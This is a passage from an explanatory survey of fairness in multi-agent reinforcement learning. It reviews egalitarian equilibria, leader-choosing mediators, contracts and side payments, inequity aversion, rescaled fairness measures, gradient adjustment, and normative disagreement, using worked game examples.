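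Mutual cooperation meets the condition, but so do many unequal outcomes. For example, the agents could settle on a pattern in which agent 1 defects in 40% of rounds while agent 2 always cooperates. Their average payoffs are then 3.4 and 2.2, and agent 2 accepts this because it would otherwise get 2. Threats can hold agents to a fair outcome once they expect it, but they don't determine whether the agents settle on a fair outcome or an unequal one.

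Some fair outcomes don't meet the condition. Agents can't push each other off the shared resource square, so the first to arrive can secure almost 1 per step, while turn-taking gives it only 0.24. No threat within the episode can make it leave. In the running example, the others could hold agent 1 to the equal returns of policy C only if they could push its return below 4.5.

*A Polynomial-time Nash Equilibrium Algorithm for Repeated Stochastic Games* (Munoz de Cote and Littman, 2008) presents an algorithm for two-player games with states, like those in reinforcement learning. The algorithm looks for one particular fair outcome, the *egalitarian point*, and uses threats to support it where possible. The egalitarian point is the efficient outcome that maximizes the smaller of the two players' gains over their minmax payoffs. In the prisoner's dilemma, this is mutual cooperation, where each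 agent gains 1. As in Nash bargaining, equality applies to the gains, so an agent with a stronger position keeps its advantage. The algorithm runs in polynomial time, but it needs a complete description of the game, so agents that learn by trial and error can't use it directly.

Approximate Markov tit-for-tat is a learned version of the same idea. *Normative Disagreement as a Challenge for Cooperative AI* (Stastny, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2021) extends it to arbitrary welfare functions. An agent trains a cooperative policy that maximizes the chosen welfare function and a separate punishment policy, which it uses when it detects that the other agent has departed from the cooperative policy. Each agent must know the other's rewards during and after training. It must also recognize defection correctly, which becomes difficult when the two agents have different ideas of fairness.

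### Mediators that choose the leader

In a *Stackelberg game*, one agent, the leader, moves first and the others respond. Leading can be a large advantage. Suppose two agents want to go out together, but agent 1 prefers the cinema and agent 2 prefers the ballet. Each gets 2 for its favorite and 1 for the other's, and both get 0 if they go to different places. The leader picks its favorite and the follower goes along. Over four evenings, a permanent leader gets 8 and its follower gets 4, but if the agents take turns leading, each gets 6.

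*Emergence of Fair Leaders via Mediators in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* uses a *mediator*, a separate learning program that maximizes the fairness of the agents' expected returns. This mediator mostly just decides which agent leads at each stage, while others recommend actions or act on the agents' behalf. The fairness measure can be max-min, generalized Gini or Nash welfare, though all the experiments use max-min.

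A mediator that simply picks the leader with the fairest expected outcome gives the agents no reason to behave fairly once they lead. The paper therefore adds each agent's past rewards to the information the mediator uses to choose. An agent that took too much earlier is less likely to lead again.

The paper demonstrates the effect in a four-step version of the game of Chicken. A leader that goes straight gets a reward of 7 and leaves the follower with 2, while a leader that brakes gives both agents 6. A simple mediator selects agent A as leader if its past rewards are no higher than B's, and B otherwise. Agent A learned to brake in the first three steps and go straight in the last, which gives it a total of 25 and B a total of 20.

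Cooperation doesn't unravel here, although everyone knows when the game ends, because leading is valuable even in the last step. Every step except the last therefore has a later reward attached to it. If A went straight in step 3, it would gain 1, but B would lead in step 4 and could leave A with 2 instead of 7.

For that step, the mediator threatens to move rewards between the agents after the game. The transfer can be as large as the biggest difference between two agents' final rewards, which is 5 in Chicken. If A goes straight, the transfer can leave it with as little as 2, compared with 6 if it brakes. With this threat, A learned to brake in all four steps, so no transfer was needed.

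The experiments compared the full method with a fixed leader, alternating leaders, a vote among the agents, and two weaker mediators, one that ignored past rewards and one that lacked the final threat. The games were Chicken, a prisoner's dilemma in which the follower always copies the leader, and a task in which the leader decides which resources the group collects. In that task, a selfish choice gives the leader a reward of 5 and the follower 1, while a fair choice gives both 4. Each game had versions with two and four agents, and every method had five training runs.

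The full method reached the best possible minimum return in Chicken and came close in the prisoner's dilemma, where the mediator also has to give every agent its turn as leader. In the resource task with two agents, the weaker mediators did just as well if one agent had no selfish option, because making that agent the leader was enough. When every agent had a selfish option, only the full method consistently led to fair choices. Results with voting varied widely because selfish agents often failed to agree on a leader.

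In each of these games, the fair action also gives the larger total return (12 versus 9 in Chicken, 3 versus 1 in the prisoner's dilemma, and 8 versus 6 in the resource task). The mediator never had to give up total return for equality, so the tests don't show how it would choose between policies like B and C.

The paper also proves that learning converges to a fair equilibrium under strong conditions. The agents and the mediator must know exactly how the environment works, and leading must always be an advantage in the long run. In every state, exactly one action must give the leader the best chance of leading again. The paper states that this action is also the fairest, but does not prove this in general. Followers must respond in a predictable, short-sighted way, which removes much of the usual difficulty. In an ordinary prisoner's dilemma, for example, a follower that saw the leader cooperate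 would defect.

Self-interested agents might not accept such a mediator. The paper argues that a trusted central party avoids the disagreements of a vote, but the agents in its setup cannot decline. In four steps of Chicken, an agent gets 24 with the mediator. Without it, an agent that led half the time and went straight whenever it led would get 18, so it should accept. An agent that always led would get 28 without the mediator, so it should refuse. A voluntary mediator would therefore need to offer something else to the agents that most need restraining, because they have the least reason to delegate.

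In *Beyond Mandatory Federations*, Dong, Li and colleagues make participation optional. A federation maintains one shared policy that aims for a high average reward and another that aims for equal rewards. Agents that join send in their own policy parameters and are penalized during training for moving too far from the shared ones. Dong and colleagues report that agents that opted out received lower rewards, which would be a good reason to join. However, the agents don't learn whether to join, because the list of members is an input to the training algorithm. An agent might do better still by joining and then retraining on its own return, and a deviation test would measure this.

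The federation's measure of equality is also questionable, because it penalizes differences between rewards at each step. In the shared resource square, one of the paper's test environments, such a measure can't distinguish turn-taking from a monopoly.

### Contracts and side payments

Agents can also change their incentives by agreeing on payments in advance. *Get It in Writing* (Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell, 2022) defines a *contract* as a rule for how much reward moves between agents for each state and combination of actions. One agent proposes a contract before the game starts. If all the others accept, it applies until the end; otherwise, the game goes ahead unchanged. Agents can still choose any action, but the contract changes what they earn from it.

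One of the paper's examples is the prisoner's dilemma used here, with 4 subtracted from every payoff. Under the contract, a defector pays the other agent 1.5. In the numbers used here, the payoffs become:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Agent 1 defects** | 2.5, 2.5 | 2, 2 |

If both defect, the payments cancel out. Cooperating is now better whatever the other agent does, so mutual cooperation is the only equilibrium. Any payment above 1 has this effect. Both agents also want to sign, because without the contract they would defect and get 2 each.

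A promise to share rewards must be binding. If agents can only give each other rewards voluntarily during the game, a method known as *gifting*, a selfish agent keeps the reward it promised. Christoffersen and colleagues cite a proof that gifting can't change a game's Nash equilibria.

Their main theorem covers games in which every agent observes the full state. If one agent proposes the contract and the set of possible contracts is rich enough, every *subgame-perfect* equilibrium maximizes the total return. In such an equilibrium, no agent relies on a threat that it would not want to carry out.

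However, the theorem does not guarantee an equal split. The other agents accept any contract that leaves them no worse off than refusal, so the proposer can keep the whole gain. In the prisoner's dilemma, agent 1 can propose the contract above and charge agent 2 a signing fee of 1. Agent 2 then gets 2, the same as without a contract, and agent 1 gets 4. The total rises from 4 to 6, and agent 1 gets all of the increase.

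Christoffersen and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest limiting the size of transfers, which might reduce the total return. Letting several agents make proposals within one game is a risky alternative, because an agent might first steer the game into a state where it can demand more for accepting the next proposal. The equilibrium may then no longer maximize the total return. Drawing a single proposer by lot before the game avoids this problem. Each agent in the prisoner's dilemma would then expect a return of $(4+2)/2 = 3$, though in any one game one agent would still get 4 and the other 2.

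When rewards can move between agents, equality doesn't have to reduce the total. The team in the running example could follow policy A, which has a total of 19, and use payments to give each agent 6.33, more than the 4.5 each gets under policy C. This requires rewards that are worth the same to everyone and that agents can hand over, such as money, whereas drivers can't hand over the minutes they save at a traffic light.

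The experiments covered five games with two, four and eight agents. In Cleanup, agents that benefited from apples could pay others for each piece of waste they removed from the river. In a traffic simulation, an ambulance stuck behind a line of cars lost 100 per time step while each car lost only 1, so the ambulance could pay the cars to let it through. Without payments, the cars would have to slow down and get nothing in return.

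Ordinary training with contracts reached the best total reward in the prisoner's dilemma but often failed in complicated games. Early in training, agents don't know how to act under a contract, so they misjudge good proposals. Christoffersen and colleagues therefore split training into two stages. For the first nine tenths of training, agents play under random contracts and learn how to act under each. They then keep this behavior fixed and learn which contracts to propose and accept.

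With this method, contracts raised the total return well above what separately trained agents achieved in nearly all the tests. The total usually matched or exceeded that of a central controller trained to maximize it, which struggled with the large number of joint actions. The main exception was Harvest with two agents, where the field was so large that they rarely interfered with each other. The results include only totals over all agents, so they don't show how unequal the signed contracts were.

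The second stage of training also weakens the requirement that everyone agree. To help agents explore, it counts the acceptance of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer. With eight agents, a contract could therefore take effect in training even if others would have rejected it.

Outside a simulation, somebody has to observe what each agent did and enforce the transfers. The theorem also allows transfers of up to $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the largest possible reward, which is 100 times at $\gamma = 0.99$. An agent that can't transfer that much has less to lose from defecting. Designers had to work out by hand which behavior each contract should reward or penalize, and they may not know this in an unfamiliar environment.

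### Guilt, envy and the agent's own reward

Another approach changes what each agent learns to want. Hughes, Leibo and colleagues (2018), in *Inequity aversion improves cooperation in intertemporal social dilemmas*, adapt a model that the economists Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt developed to explain human behavior. In a game with a single step, agent $i$ maximizes

$$u_i = r_i - \frac{a_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_j - r_i,\,0) - \frac{b_i}{N-1}\sum_{j\neq i}\max(r_i - r_j,\,0).$$

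The first penalty applies when others have more than the agent, and the second applies when the agent has more than others. Hughes and colleagues describe the penalties as simple models of envy and guilt.

In the prisoner's dilemma, an agent with guilt weight $b$ that defects against a cooperator is ahead by 3, so its payoff is worth $4 - 3b$. Cooperating is at least as good if $b$ is at least 1/3. Envy discourages an agent from cooperating with a defector, because cooperating would leave it behind. Mutual defection therefore remains an equilibrium for any weights, just as it did with logarithmic altruism.

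In longer games, rewards arrive at different times, so the method compares running totals in which older rewards fade:

$$e_i^t = \gamma\lambda\, e_i^{t-1} + r_i^t.$$

Here $\lambda$, between 0 and 1, controls how fast they fade. The agent then incurs the penalties at every step, so even a small weight can have a large effect. The best guilt weight in the experiments was only 0.05. Suppose $\gamma\lambda = 0.95$ and an agent is already ahead of everyone else. Eating one more apple adds 0.05 to its penalty immediately and a total of 1 over time, including that first 0.05, which cancels the apple's reward of 1.

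Hughes and colleagues tested groups of five agents in Cleanup and Harvest. Both games let agents fine each other, which reduces the fining agent's reward by 1 and the fined agent's by 50. With unmodified rewards, the agents failed to cooperate in either game. Guilt led agents to cooperate in Cleanup, where two of the five regularly cleaned the river. A guilty agent that is ahead can reduce its penalty by cleaning, since this produces apples for the others. Envy didn't help in Cleanup because fining an agent doesn't directly make cleaning more attractive.

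In Harvest, the results were reversed. Guilt helped only a little, but a single envious agent among five was enough to prevent overharvesting. It fined agents that took too much, and they learned to hold back. Delaying the penalties removed the benefits of both guilt and envy. The penalties evidently help agents connect a selfish action with damage that becomes apparent only much later.

Guilt restrains only the agent that has it, so an agent without guilt can exploit the others. Hughes and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and found that most of the group had to have guilt for cooperation to work. An envious agent, by contrast, penalizes selfish behavior in others, whatever their rewards are. This threat is similar to retaliation in repeated play. An agent whose owner removed its guilt would gain, but it would still risk fines from its envious neighbors.

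When envy was the means of enforcement, though, the group lost much of its return to fines. Envy can also lead agents to destroy rewards. In a small game with two separate rooms, one agent started with twice as many apples as the other, and the poorer agent could press a button to remove the richer one's remaining apples. Envious agents pressed it, although they gained no apples by doing so. Their objective therefore violates the efficiency property from the start of this text, since its value can rise when one agent loses and nobody gains.

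### Agents with unequal opportunities

Guilt and envy compare raw rewards, which can be misleading when agents have unequal opportunities. Demir, Aydın and colleagues (2026), in *Fairness over Equality*, illustrate this with a prisoner's dilemma in which agent 2 has a previous conviction and always gets five extra years in prison:

| | Agent 2 cooperates | Agent 2 defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 cooperates** | −1, −6 | −3, −5 |
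| **Agent 1 defects** | 0, −8 | −2, −7 |

When both agents cooperate, agent 2 receives 5 less than agent 1. If agent 2 defects, it gains 1 and reduces the gap to 2. The envy term is meant to encourage cooperation, but here it raises the benefit of defecting from 1 to $1 + 3a$, where $a$ is the envy weight. At the weight of 5 that worked best for Hughes and colleagues, the benefit is 16.

The proposed correction compares agents by how well each does relative to its own possibilities. It rescales an agent's running total to

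$$\hat e_i = \frac{e_i - e_i^{\min}}{e_i^{\max} - e_i^{\min}},$$

where the minimum and maximum are the agent's own lowest and highest totals so far. In the example, mutual cooperation puts both agents at 0.67, so neither feels envy or guilt. If agent 2 defects against a cooperator, it moves to 1 and agent 1 to 0, so agent 2 now feels guilt. The rescaled gap is only 1, while the raw gain from defecting is also 1, so the guilt weight must be at least 1 to prevent defection.

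Demir and colleagues also let a designer give each agent its own multiplier for guilt and envy, with larger values for agents whose actions affect others more. In their version, agents no longer need to know everyone's rewards at every step. Each agent a neighbor can see shares its own current total and its older estimates for the rest. As with FEN's gossip, this works only if the agents report truthfully.

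The experiments applied the corrections to inequity aversion and to a related method, *social value orientation*, which penalizes an agent when the ratio of the others' average reward to its own departs from a target. In the Coins game, two agents collect coins of two colors, and each agent is penalized when the other takes a coin of its color. In one version, coins were worth 1.5 to one agent and 0.5 to the other, with penalties of 3 and 1 respectively. Agents without social rewards took coins of both colors and had an average return of about zero, as expected if each takes half the coins of each color. With the corrected inequity aversion, both agents learned to take only coins of their own color, and did so faster than with the original version.

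In Harvest, five agents received a reward of 0.5 per apple and five received 1.5. Under the original inequity aversion, the disadvantaged agents stopped moving, and the others collected all the remaining apples. Under the original social value orientation, the disadvantaged agents appeared to target the advantaged ones with a beam that temporarily removes them from the game, since this narrowed the gap in rewards. The corrections largely eliminated both problems.

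The rescaling also has weaknesses. It uses the range that an agent has experienced so far, which may be much smaller than what it could achieve. An agent at its highest total so far has the same score whether that total is 1 or 10. An agent that never gets a turn on the shared resource square has a minimum and maximum of zero, so its score is undefined.

A designer must also decide which differences deserve correction. If both agents collect the same number of their own coins, the advantaged one gets three times as much reward, and the method treats this as fair. That seems right if the agents' rewards are only measured on different scales, but less so if the rewards are litres of water. The same question arose with Nash welfare, which also ignores the scale of each agent's returns.

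### When the individual and fair gradients conflict

During training, an agent's own return and the shared objective each have a gradient. If these gradients are more than 90 degrees apart, a step along one makes the other objective worse. Adding them can then worsen the objective with the smaller gradient.

One remedy, also used when training a single network on several tasks, is to remove the part of one gradient that opposes the other. Suppose a policy has two parameters, one for how often the agent cleans the river and one for how it moves. The gradient of the agent's own return is (−1, 1), and the gradient of the fair objective is (1, 0.5). The gradients conflict because their dot product, $-1 + 0.5 = -0.5$, is negative. Removing the part of the fair gradient that opposes the agent's own gradient leaves (0.75, 0.75). A small step in this direction improves the fair objective and has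 no first-order effect on the agent's own return.

In *Fair Cooperation in Mixed-Motive Games via Conflict-Aware Gradient Adjustment*, Kim and Sycara (2025) rebalance the individual and collective gradients when the two conflict. They aim to raise the collective return without leaving individual agents behind.

Removing conflicts in this way works only if some direction harms neither objective. In the prisoner's dilemma, each agent has a single parameter, the probability of cooperating. Raising it by a small amount $\delta$ lowers the agent's own payoff by $\delta$ and raises the other's by $2\delta$. Removing the conflicting part of the update leaves nothing, so the agent's probability of cooperating stays the same. Both agents would gain if they raised their probabilities together, but neither agent's own gradient reflects this.

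Gradient adjustment also doesn't change the game. It can find improvements that don't lower an agent's return, and it may prevent training from neglecting some members of a team. But an owner who cares only about one agent's return can switch the adjustment off, follow the individual gradient, and gain as much from deviating as before.

### When designers choose different fair functions

All these remedies assume that the agents know which fair outcome to reach. But two companies may train their agents separately, using different but reasonable welfare functions, and the agents may meet only after deployment. Stastny and colleagues call this difference *normative disagreement*.

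Their simplest example is a game in which two agents must choose the same action:

| | Agent 2 plays B | Agent 2 plays S |
|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 plays B** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Agent 1 plays S** | 0, 0 | 2, 2 |

Maximizing the sum of returns selects B, where the sum is 5, over S, where it is 4. Max-min welfare selects S, where the lower return is 2, over B, where it is 1. Nash welfare selects a coin toss between B and S, visible to both agents, with expected returns of 3 and 1.5. If one agent maximizes the sum and the other maximizes the minimum, the first may play B and the second S, and both get nothing.

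Agents can fail to coordinate even when their designers both use alpha-fairness, if the designers pick different parameters. With $\alpha = 0.5$, welfare is higher for B (6) than for S (about 5.66). With $\alpha = 2$, it is higher for S (−1) than for B (−1.25).

Neither agent defects here in the usual sense, since both lose if their actions differ. Better enforcement wouldn't solve the problem and could make it worse. In another of the paper's games, two agents on a grid can collect one kind of coin only together, which gives the largest total but benefits one of them more. The less fortunate agent can also collect a second kind of coin alone. An agent that cares about inequality expects the less fortunate agent to do this occasionally. An agent that maximizes the total sometimes punishes this as defection, so the threat meant to protect a fair outcome is used against an agent that is trying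 to be fair.

Stastny and colleagues compared these two games with two ordinary social dilemmas, the repeated prisoner's dilemma and a version of the Coins game. They used tit-for-tat agents with explicit welfare functions, and agents trained with LOLA, a method in which each agent takes account of how the other learns. They compared pairs that had trained separately with a baseline of pairs that had trained together. They scored each pair by how close it came to the optimal outcome under whichever welfare function suited it best, so no pair lost points for its choice of function.

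In the social dilemmas, separately trained agents typically still cooperated. In the two games with several fair outcomes, separately trained agents with the same welfare function did slightly worse than agents trained together, and those with different welfare functions did much worse. LOLA agents had no explicit welfare function, but they also failed to coordinate because separate training runs settled on different outcomes.

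The proposed remedy gives each agent a list of acceptable welfare functions. An agent starts with one of them. If it sees that the other agent is following a different function, it draws again from its list, and it punishes only behavior that fits none of the acceptable functions. In the two-action game, agents came close to an efficient outcome when their lists shared at least one function, and coordination failed only when they shared none.

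The weakness of this approach is that a flexible agent is easy to exploit. If agent 2 accepts both the sum and max-min welfare while agent 1 accepts only the sum, they end up playing B, which agent 1 prefers. The choice of list is itself a game. Ignoring the rounds lost while the agents adjust, and assuming that two flexible agents are equally likely to settle on B or S, the payoffs are:

| | Agent 2 accepts both | Agent 2 accepts only max-min |
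|---|---|---|
| **Agent 1 accepts both** | 3, 1.5 | 2, 2 |
| **Agent 1 accepts only the sum** | 4, 1 | 0, 0 |

Each designer does best by being inflexible if the other is flexible, and worst if both are inflexible. Stastny and colleagues regard this trade-off between robust cooperation and protection against exploitation as fundamental. Their method also needs a fixed list of functions, a hand-written rule for switching between them and knowledge of the other agent's rewards. They suggest that future work could train agents to discuss which principles to apply, but two designers could also disagree about how such a discussion should end.
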